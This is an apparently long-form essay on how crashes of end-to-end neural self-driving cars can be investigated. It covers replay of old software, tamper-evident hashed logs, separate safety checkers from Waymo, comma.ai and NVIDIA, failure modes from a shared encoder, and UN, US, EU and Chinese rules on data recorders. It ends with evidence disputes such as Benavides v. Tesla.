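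Closed-loop results depend on how well the simulation imitates people. The simulator's designers have to decide, for example, whether a pedestrian who heard the brakes would have stopped or run, and a manufacturer that builds its own simulator has an interest in the result. An investigator should treat the result as an estimate and ask to see it under several assumptions.

Assumptions about how people would have reacted matter less over very short periods. Koopman calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided contact by braking any time up to 0.78 seconds before impact. The pedestrian would have had little time to react differently, so it is reasonable to leave her movement as recorded. The same approach would be much weaker for testing a lane change ten seconds earlier.

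### Keeping old versions

An update can replace the weights in every car overnight. If the manufacturer doesn't keep the earlier release, it can no longer replay any crash from before the update, however good the recordings are.

Waymo's school bus recall shows why investigators may need both the old and the updated software. In December 2025 the company filed the recall because its cars might drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. It had already updated the software in all affected cars by 17 November. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and in 2026 it opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

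With both releases, engineers could run the old software on the later incidents and the new software on the earlier ones. If both versions fail to stop in a later incident, the update probably didn't address its cause. If only the new one fails, the update may have introduced the fault. A recording is enough for these comparisons because they concern whether the car first decides to stop.

Old weights take little storage. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, which would take up 68 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the models in cars are generally smaller. A hundred releases of that size would need 6.8 terabytes, less than the hypothetical rig would produce in four hours of raw video.

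To run a decision again, the manufacturer has to store the compiled program along with the source code, because compiling the source again with newer tools can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the result. It also needs the libraries, the map as it stood that day and a working computer of the right type. Each car's log should record which software release the car was running, since an update may take weeks to reach the whole fleet.

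### Hashes and signatures

Replay makes the recording more valuable as evidence, which increases the incentive to alter it. Hashes can expose such changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing one pixel in an hour of video would produce a completely different hash.

The car can link its records by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

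hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

If someone later edits the record from 21:14:07, every fingerprint from then on stops matching. Deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain too. Deleting records from the end does not, so the car should also number its records and send the latest fingerprint to an outside server every few seconds.

A chain alone can't stop someone who controls the whole log from editing a record and recomputing everything after it. Digital signatures make this harder. The car signs each fingerprint with a secret key locked in a chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the manufacturer also has a copy of the secret key, outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer. Sending the fingerprints to a regulator or insurer as the car produces them removes much of the need for that trust, without revealing what the log contains.

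openpilot's image-processing test uses an older hash function, SHA1, according to Qodo. That is fine for catching accidental changes. It would be a poor choice for evidence, because in 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA1 fingerprint.

Manufacturers could also publish the fingerprint of every software release before sending it to cars. An investigator given a model to replay could then check that it's the one the car was running, rather than a version improved since.

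None of this proves that a record was accurate when the car made it. A misaligned camera produces a false picture, and the car still signs it. Replay helps a little, because the logged path has to follow from the logged images. If someone altered only the path, an outsider who reran the software would find a mismatch. To escape detection, the forger would have to find images that lead the original network to the false path, and do so before the car sent its fingerprints.

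## A separate checker with its own log

Replaying a decision requires the original software, suitable hardware and a lot of stored video. Developers can get a much smaller record by placing a separate checker between the fused network and the car's controls. The network proposes a path, and the checker tests it against stated limits before the car follows it. The network is still just as hard to interpret, but the checker's verdict is an intermediate decision in the sense used earlier, because it is settled, it can be named, and the car relies on it.

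### What the checker does and records

For each rule, the checker computes a margin. If the rule sets a minimum, such as a distance from other road users, the margin is

m = measured value − minimum allowed

For a maximum, such as a speed limit, the margin is the limit minus the planned value. The checker accepts the path if no margin is negative. Otherwise it can alter the path, request another from the network or switch to a fallback, such as braking in the lane.

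Suppose the second car in the opening example had a checker with its own object detector. The car is travelling at 38 km/h, and its planned path runs through the person with the box.

| Entry | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Straight on at 38 km/h | What the network would have done alone |
| Rule tested | Stay at least 1 metre from any object | Which limit applied |
| Measured margin | 0 − 1 = −1 metre, at an unknown object 22 metres ahead | Where the path broke the rule, and by how much |
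| Verdict | Rejected | That the checker stopped the path |
| Action taken | Brake in the lane at 5 m/s² | What the controls received |

Braking at that rate, the car would stop in about 11 metres.

The log should record the car's action separately from the command because a driver may intervene first or the car may not carry out the command. If the checker alters a path, the log should include both versions. For example, if a log of UniAD included only the final path, a swerve caused by the occupancy formula would look like the planner's output.

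These entries are small enough that a manufacturer can record accepted paths as well as rejected ones. Twenty rules at 8 bytes each, ten times a second, come to about 5.8 megabytes an hour. A rejection can also trigger the car to save video. That would capture some near misses that involve no hard braking, as long as the checker detects the cyclist that the planner missed.

### Waymo's validation layer

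In December 2025, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its generative model produces. In August 2026, it added that the layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable" for expanding safely at level 4, where cars drive without human supervision under defined conditions.

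The August post also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is unclear how much of the layer consists of written rules. Even a fixed limit can depend on a trained estimate. To apply a rule such as "stay a metre away from pedestrians", the checker has to forecast where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and a neural network may well produce that forecast.

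Suppose the log shows a collision risk of 0.31 and a limit of 0.30. An investigator can tell why the checker rejected the path, but not why the risk was 0.31 instead of 0.29. To find out, she might have to probe the checker's network as she would the planner's. If the log included the forecast positions, she could compare them with where the pedestrian actually went. Neither post describes what the layer records or how often it rejects a path.

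### openpilot's safety processor

comma.ai's openpilot has a much simpler checker. A small processor called the panda sits between the driving software and the car's internal network. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai post about older hardware, describes a variable in the panda named "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it. When it is clear, the panda blocks control messages.

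The panda also limits the commands it lets through, so the car can't change course faster than the driver can react. According to comma.ai's page *Safety*, the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways. At 50 km/h, it travels 12.5 metres in that time.

Engineers can explain verdicts like these by reading the code. According to the older post, none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so developers can replace the driving model without changing the checks. But these checks don't test whether the road is clear. Driving straight into a stopped police car requires no sharp steering, so the panda would have nothing to block. Its record could help NHTSA establish whether the system was allowed to control the car, but would probably add little else to the agency's investigation of openpilot crashes into stopped or slow vehicles.

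comma.ai's reason for accepting this is that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a level 2 system, where the driver must supervise at all times. A driverless car can't rely on that. If its checker rejects a path on a bend at 100 km/h, the car needs another path at once.

An investigator also has to find out which version of the checker was running. comma.ai lets other developers modify the safety code if they keep its full set of tests, pass them all and stop using the openpilot trademark. It threatens to ban developers who break its rules, and their users, from its servers. According to the documentation for opendbc, which contains the safety code, the official releases disable some of the panda's modes, but people can compile their own version to use them. The log should therefore include the panda's software version and mode as well as the version of the driving model.

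### NVIDIA's second driving stack

NVIDIA checks its learned driver with a complete conventional driving system, or stack. A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows the conventional stack, with modules for perception, prediction and planning, beside an end-to-end model. Either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" goes to the controls after safety guardrails. NVIDIA announced a version of this design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which still needs a human driver to supervise. The end-to-end stack does the core driving, and the conventional stack runs in parallel for redundancy and guardrails.

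Ralf Herrtwich, who directs automotive software at NVIDIA, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack "always drives correctly, but sometimes not entirely comfortably". NVIDIA therefore uses the learned model to generate paths that the classical stack would never have produced, and the classical stack checks whether they are safe.

The classical stack could produce a fuller log than a list of limits would, because it has named objects and forecasts that an investigator can compare with video. The car could also record the path the classical stack would have chosen. If that path included braking and the accepted one didn't, an engineer would have a reason to examine the scene even though the checker had approved the plan.

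Herrtwich said NVIDIA filters out perhaps 2% of the model's output and expects to reach 0.2% after a few iterations. If the model produced ten paths a second and the percentage counted each path, there would be 720 rejections an hour at 2% and 72 at 0.2%. Most rejections would presumably lead to small corrections.

DVN asked how NVIDIA would answer authorities worried about one black box checking another. Herrtwich replied that the system isn't truly a black box, because its "training data is curated and traceable". Traceable training data helps investigators see what a network learned from, but not why it proposed a particular path at 21:14:07. The classical stack is a better answer to the authorities' concern, at least for showing why the path passed the check.

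In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails in its Halos safety system as "deterministic, rule-based functions". A deterministic checker always gives the same result for the same inputs, so it is easier to replay than a planner that starts from random numbers. NVIDIA also lists a "scenario data recorder" in Halos but doesn't specify whether it stores the guardrails' results.

### Why a path was proposed, and why a bad one passed

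A rejection shows why the car didn't follow a path, but not why the network proposed it. In the example above, the network may have failed to detect the person or predicted that they would step back. An engineer still needs probes and altered recordings to find out which. But the checker gives her more failures to study without anyone being hurt.

If the checker accepts a path and the car crashes, the log can help explain why. If it correctly places a cyclist beside the path and shows that the path cleared the limit by 0.1 metres, the limit was probably too loose. If it omits the cyclist, the checker lacked the information it needed. A log that recorded only "accepted" would not distinguish between these cases.

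Sometimes none of the checker's rules cover the danger. The Cruise software didn't check for collisions between other road users, so a log of every rule it tested would have contained no failure of that kind. An investigator needs the full list of rules to notice that one is missing.

### When the planner and checker miss the same person

The cheapest way to give a checker an object list is to take one from the planner's own encoder, the part of the network that turns sensor data into latent vectors. Write *x* for the sensor data, *z* for the latent vector, *a* for the proposed path, *r* for the object list and *v* for the verdict:

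z = f(x)

a = g(z)

r = q(z)

v = c(a, r)

Both the planner *g* and the checker *c* depend on the encoder *f*. Suppose *f* turns the dark image of the person with the box into almost the same vector as an image of an empty road. The planner proposes driving straight ahead. The object list is empty, so the checker finds nothing near the path, and the car logs "collision rule: clear; path accepted".

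The entry records the calculation accurately, but the road was not clear. An investigator who treated the verdict as independent confirmation would be counting the same mistake twice. If the person had appeared in *r* and the planner had failed to respond, the checker would have rejected the path. A checker that shares the planner's encoder can therefore catch planning faults but will miss many perception faults.

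Sharing an encoder can greatly weaken the protection. Suppose the planner and the checker each miss one such person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million cases. In general,

P(both miss) = P(planner misses) × P(checker misses, given that the planner missed)

If the shared encoder causes half of the planner's misses and the checker misses those people too, the last term is at least 0.5. Both then miss about one person in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer could estimate the real ones by testing both components on the same scenes.

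Waymo's checker seems to rely partly on its driving model. According to Waymo's December post, the structured objects from the model support safety validation during the drive, and one decoder generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer may also have its own perception, but the post doesn't specify, so it would be wrong to assume that Waymo's log would show "clear" in the case above.

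NVIDIA claims more separation. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, and Halos includes perception among the guardrail functions. Separate software stacks can still fail for the same reason. Glare can blind a camera that both stacks use, and both may have learned from images that include few people carrying boxes.

Different types of sensor help with this, and Herrtwich considers a camera-only system unlikely at level 4. A lidar reflection from the box shows that something is there, even if no network can classify it. Similarly, detecting "occupied space" was enough to make the Cruise car brake.

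The log should therefore identify the source of each measurement. Otherwise, a "clear" verdict based on the planner's object list would look identical to one based on a separate lidar check, which is much stronger evidence.

### Whether driverless cars need a checker

Waymo argues for a checker largely because of the scale at which it operates. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end designs and found that they couldn't "meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argued that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't reload after a mistake. A dangerous error that occurs once in a million miles might never affect a private owner, but it would occur about 200 times over Waymo's 200 million miles.

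That is a good reason to want some protection against rare errors, but it doesn't show how well this layer works. Neither the interview nor Waymo's posts compare its cars with and without the layer. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to embrace work to its competitive advantage.

Developers of simpler fused systems object to hand-built components in general. Explaining why Tesla gave up its modular approach, the company's Elluswamy said in a talk quoted by Understanding AI that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve's Kendall said the approach his company rejected splits driving into "a bunch of different components" that developers "largely hand-engineer".

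The objection partly applies to a checker too, although neither man was talking about one. A checker needs far fewer rules than a hand-written planner because it only has to recognise unacceptable paths. But Elluswamy's example of briefly entering an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle would break a simple rule against crossing the centre line. Engineers would have to write an exception, then probably another for a parked lorry, and would again be writing rules for rare cases, which developers had hoped to avoid.

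False alarms are another drawback. Elluswamy and Kendall don't mention them in these remarks, but Uber built in the braking delay at Tempe because it feared them. A checker that reviewed ten paths a second and wrongly rejected one in 10,000 would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one caused hard braking, the checker's developers would be under pressure to loosen its limits. Hand-written corrections can also make a path worse, as UniAD's occupancy formula seems to have done in the PARA-Drive tests.

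The companies may disagree less about whether to have a separate safety component than about who should write its rules. According to Understanding AI, Wayve has written about an "Emergency Reflex subsystem" that works with latent representations and could use additional types of sensor. If that component can stop the car, its outputs would be worth logging too, though they might be as hard to explain as any other network's.

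Engineers could settle part of the argument by running each path in the rejection logs through closed-loop simulation and counting how many would have led to a collision and how many were harmless. The result would be an estimate, but it would be more informative than a rejection rate alone, because Herrtwich's 2% could represent hundreds of prevented mistakes an hour or hundreds of needless corrections.

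## What the law requires to be stored, and who can obtain it

Manufacturers can mostly choose whether to log internal results, such as a planner's scores or a checker's verdicts. The law mainly requires records of the car's behaviour, including who was driving, how fast the car was going, whether it braked and what warnings it gave. Speed and braking mean the same thing in every car, so a regulator can require a record of them without knowing how the software works. Internal results differ between designs, so a rule requiring the entry "unknown object, 22 metres ahead" would have to cover cars whose software never produces such a result.

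### Event data recorders

An event data recorder (EDR) records a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use, but keeps the data only if something triggers it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the requirements for EDRs in countries that apply UN vehicle rules. In the United States, the federal regulation Part 563 sets them for manufacturers that choose to fit a recorder. Under both, a change in speed of about 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds is one of the triggers.

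Hitting a person rarely changes a car's speed that much. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 38 km/h hits a 70 kg person and the two move on together, the car loses

38 × 70 / (1,800 + 70) ≈ 1.4 km/h

The EDR in either car from the opening example might therefore save nothing unless something else triggered it, such as a bonnet springing up to protect pedestrians. Negotiators are still working on the triggers for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises negotiations on vehicle rules.

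### Data storage systems for automated driving

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when and how an automated system was driving. Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, their advice to the British government, that DSSAD data can confirm whether the system was in control. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, required time-stamped entries for events such as the system being switched on or asking the driver to take over.

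The DSSAD in the second car from the opening example might contain "system on, 20:51:30" and "collision detected, 21:14:09", with no takeover request in between. A court could conclude from these entries that the software was driving, but could not tell what it had registered.

When nobody is driving, the automated system may be the "only witness of a collision event", according to *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) from SAE, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers. The document recommends a minimum set of data and a common format. The recommendation is voluntary, so it doesn't give an investigator a right to the data.

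### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum voted on two texts with different legal force. The first, UN Regulation 185, is part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law.

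Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 agreement that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027. A country can agree to the regulation but decline to start applying it on that date.

The global technical regulation doesn't bind any manufacturer by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, are expected to start incorporating some or all of it. A country that finds it can't do so explains why in writing. The June vote therefore didn't change what a car sold in the United States has to record.

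### What an automated car has to record

The UN group's guidance on DSSAD includes two sorts of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. The car stores a time-stamped entry when someone turns an automated feature on or off, when the car leaves the conditions the feature was designed for, and when the system falls back to a safer mode. It also stores the car's motion, sensor data, and other changing values around a triggering event such as a collision.

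Images became compulsory late in the negotiations. A correction of 16 April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), marks them as "Mandatory" and sets the recording window from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Negotiators changed the data recording requirements again before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), but that account does not suggest that they dropped the images.

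At 38 km/h a car covers about 74 metres in the 7 seconds before impact. In Tempe, Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the 7-second window would have covered every time it reclassified her. The images would have shown her crossing the road, but none of the reclassifications.

The required image resolution was still under debate at the time of the vote. The summary of a conference talk, *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026), contrasts the high-resolution data that a driving system uses from several sensors with the camera images that a DSSAD is likely to store. It gives data volume as one reason for the difference. A stored image could be too coarse to show a person in dark clothing, even if the network's input showed that person in much finer detail.

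Seven seconds of data can be too little to explain what a human driver did. Britain's Department for Transport showed the group a recording from an NTSB investigation in which the car gave a five-second alert, then an eight-second one, then a last alert telling the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A recording that began seven seconds before the crash would miss all of the five-second alert and at least one second of the next. A time-stamped entry for each alert would supply the missing information and take up almost no storage.

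### Detected objects

Regulators knew well before the vote that end-to-end systems would be a problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists a March 2025 European Commission paper on "End2End ADS Systems", another Commission paper on data about objects, and German comments on recording "objects". In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain submitted a joint proposal on "detected objects". The group then approved definitions for detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

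UN and US recorder rules list data in tables, and each item has a condition that determines when a manufacturer must record it. Defining an item doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to store it. "Mandatory" applies to every vehicle. In the US rules, "if equipped" applies only to vehicles with a certain part, such as a multi-stage airbag. "If recorded" means the manufacturer must meet the standard for that item only if it has chosen to save the data.

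Wording such as "if applicable" could work in either of these weaker ways for an object list, with very different results.

| Condition for "detected objects" | What the maker of a fused network would have to store |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | An object list, so developers would have to add an output that produces one |
| If the system produces one | Nothing, unless the network already has such an output |
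| If recorded | Nothing, unless the manufacturer already saves the list |

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries report that the definitions were approved but omit the condition attached to them. Even so, a network with no object list could comply under any of the three. It is exempt if the item is conditional, and if the item is mandatory, the developers can train a side output, as Zeng and colleagues did for vehicles in the Neural Motion Planner. The condition therefore affects what an investigator will find after a crash more than whether a fused network can be sold.

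A mandatory list might also mislead her, because a side output doesn't reach the planner. The list could even come from a separate emergency braking system with its own radar. It would then correctly record objects the car had detected, but the planner would have received none of it. To be useful as evidence of a decision, each entry would have to show which component produced the list and whether the planner received it.

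Negotiators also have to decide which things the rules should name. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", the rules' term for everyone the car has to take into account. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they put off the decision. Anyone listing object classes for a log faces a similar choice, although this debate was about how cars should drive.

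According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Japan has since collected the views of governments and industry on end-to-end driving. They broadly agree that Regulation 185 applies to these systems and that they need no special treatment. They also think it is important to explain a system's behaviour and find the root cause of a failure. Japan next wants to discuss whether this requires amendments or only revised guidance. Guidance alone seems unlikely to help an investigator if the manufacturer hasn't stored the result she needs.

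### China

China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026 and did not depend on the UN vote. It requires automated vehicles to record the state of the driving system and data around specified events such as collisions.

The Chinese government is now writing broader mandatory standards on top of the global technical regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They will apply to level 3 systems, which can hand driving back to a person, and to level 4 systems. The ministry in charge promises more detailed technical requirements than the global text contains. These could require internal results to be stored, but the ministry's announcement doesn't mention such results.

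### The United States

US law has separate rules for recording and reporting data. Part 563 has traditionally required an event data recorder to keep speed and braking data for the five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA increased this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for future vehicles. The longer recording will help investigators establish, for example, when a driver stopped steering or braking. But the required data still cover only the car and its occupants, not what any driving software detected.

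Since 2021 a separate NHTSA order, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The company describes the crash in a form and doesn't have to attach its logs. It can't report a crash until it learns of it, which took Ford weeks in the San Antonio and Philadelphia cases.

The order lets NHTSA find patterns across manufacturers, and the agency can then demand more data in an investigation. But a company could accurately report that "the vehicle struck a pedestrian" without knowing or having any record of whether its software had recognised her.

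### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act appears at first sight to go further. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. A network that steers a car at 100 km/h seems an obvious candidate for this requirement.

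Article 12 doesn't apply directly to cars, however. Before a manufacturer can sell a car model in the EU, an authority has to approve it, a process called type approval. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems in products covered by the type-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 12. Instead, the Act amended those laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

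The logging duty can therefore apply to a driving network only through vehicle rules. It could be included in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission a lot of freedom, and it could reasonably decide that a DSSAD is enough.

Even if Article 12 applied directly, it might not help much with a fused network. The article covers events, and a manufacturer could log "system on", "sensor fault" and "emergency stop" without logging any intermediate decision. If the network slows down gradually, as in the earlier example of the woman at the kerb, there may be no such event to log.

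### How much data is too much

In March 2026 the UN group chose ten EDR readings a second over two. Regulators argued that accident reconstruction needed the higher rate, while the companies that have to build the recorders objected to the burden of implementing it. The two sides still disagreed about recording rates in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

At 50 km/h a car moves 6.9 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. Hard braking can begin and end within half a second, so the higher rate helps investigators. It needs very little extra storage. Twenty values of two bytes each, recorded ten times a second for five seconds, take up 2,000 bytes, compared with 400 at the lower rate. If the burden is serious, it probably comes from the cost of redesigning and testing recorders, and of making sure they finish writing after a crash cuts the power.

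Suppliers, represented in these talks by the trade association CLEPA, have more reason to complain about storing images than about storing a few more speed readings. By the earlier estimate, eight compressed camera streams take up about 140 megabytes in 14 seconds, and the memory has to survive the crash. In February the group had still not agreed on whether storage should resist fire.

The dispute grows when regulators want recordings of near misses as well as crashes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, and CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA submitted a position on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. For the person with the box, it would be

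22 m ÷ 10.6 m/s ≈ 2.1 seconds

A trigger set at 2.5 seconds would record this scene even if the car missed the person by a few centimetres. But the car can't calculate the gap unless one of its components has detected the person, so a fused network with no object list would need a radar or a separate checker to supply the number.

Dense traffic would also set off the trigger often. Twenty saved clips a day would take up 2.8 gigabytes by the same estimate, and nearly all would show harmless events. In March the group decided that it first needed to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety. A reasonable compromise might be to save numerical data for every near miss and images only for the closest ones.

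### Privacy

Camera images can show the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to be recorded. Recorded times and locations can also reveal where the driver goes at night. EU law addresses this for ordinary EDRs by requiring the data to be anonymous. The recorder may not store the last digits of the vehicle's identification number, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

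Anonymity is harder to reconcile with a DSSAD, whose main purpose is to establish who or what was driving a particular car at a particular time. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposes a partial answer. In cars with controls for a human driver, the display would show when someone had turned the automated feature on or off, but data protection rules would restrict access to the exact times. Otherwise anyone who borrowed the car could look up when its owner had been driving.

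These concerns are a poor argument against recording internal results. The entry "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead" doesn't reveal who the pedestrian was. A list of 50 objects at 20 bytes each, saved ten times a second for 14 seconds, takes up only 140 kilobytes, a thousandth of the estimate for images. Negotiators made images compulsory even though they are far larger and intrude more on people's privacy. One advantage of images is that any car with cameras can supply them, whether or not its software names what it detects.

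### Who can open the record

The draft guidance would require manufacturers to make DSSAD data "readily available" through an interface that follows a public standard, wherever the data are stored. Investigators would no longer depend on a manufacturer's own decoding tools, as they do for many of today's records. National law would still determine who may use the interface, and the rules may differ for the car's owner, the police and someone the car has injured.

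In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an EDR the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The Act covers the recorder in the car, but doesn't give the owner a similar right to video sent to the manufacturer's server. Such a right also wouldn't help an injured pedestrian, who doesn't own the car.

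### Benavides v. Tesla

The dispute over a 2019 crash in Florida shows how much this matters. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

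Within minutes, the car sent Tesla a collision snapshot containing video and other data, then deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla maintained that it didn't have the snapshot. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer showing that the upload had happened, and Tesla eventually found the file on its servers. The company admitted mishandling the data but denied hiding it on purpose.

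On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial.

The snapshot existed and Tesla's engineers had the tools to read it, but the plaintiffs couldn't obtain it for years. A longer or more readable recording wouldn't have solved that. If the car had sent a fingerprint of the file to an outside server, as described earlier for detecting tampering, the plaintiffs could at least have proved from the start that the file existed.

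The jurors in this case had to decide whether Tesla shared responsibility for a crash in which a driver had looked away. Evidence about Tesla's warnings and its promotion of Autopilot was also relevant to that question, so the case doesn't show that jurors need an object list to reach a verdict. An engineer trying to establish why the software hadn't braked would have needed a different kind of record.

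### Redacted reports and sealed files

Outsiders may be unable to see a document even when a regulator has it. Under the Standing General Order, a company can claim three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: its written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was operating within its intended conditions. The public database then shows where and when the crash happened but omits the information most likely to explain it. In September 2026, news outlets again drew attention to US crash reports with such passages removed.

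Companies may have good reasons for some redactions, since an account of a crash can reveal to competitors how the software works and may contain details about an injured person. Withholding the software version is harder to defend, because without it nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether crashes became rarer after an update. Exponent's report on the Cruise crash was also heavily redacted, but enough remained for Koopman to reconstruct the timing. This suggests that a regulator could publish much more than a location and a date without revealing the whole design.

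The same reports described a sealed Dutch approval file for a driver-assistance system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the relevant UN rule, has chapters on validating such systems, monitoring them in use and identifying their software. An approval file could help an investigator find out whether the manufacturer had tested the car in similar scenes and what it had told the authority about the results, though it wouldn't contain the log of a later crash. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a file sealed in one country can support sales in many others.

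Sealed files will matter more under Regulation 185. The regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. For a fused network, the safety case may contain the best available evidence about how the system treats people carrying large boxes. An authority can examine the safety case before approval, but nobody else could check it using the 14 seconds of images in the car.

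The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will make it easier for injured people to get evidence through the courts. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts will also be able to require the evidence in an understandable form where that is proportionate. A file of unlabelled latent vectors might not meet that requirement.
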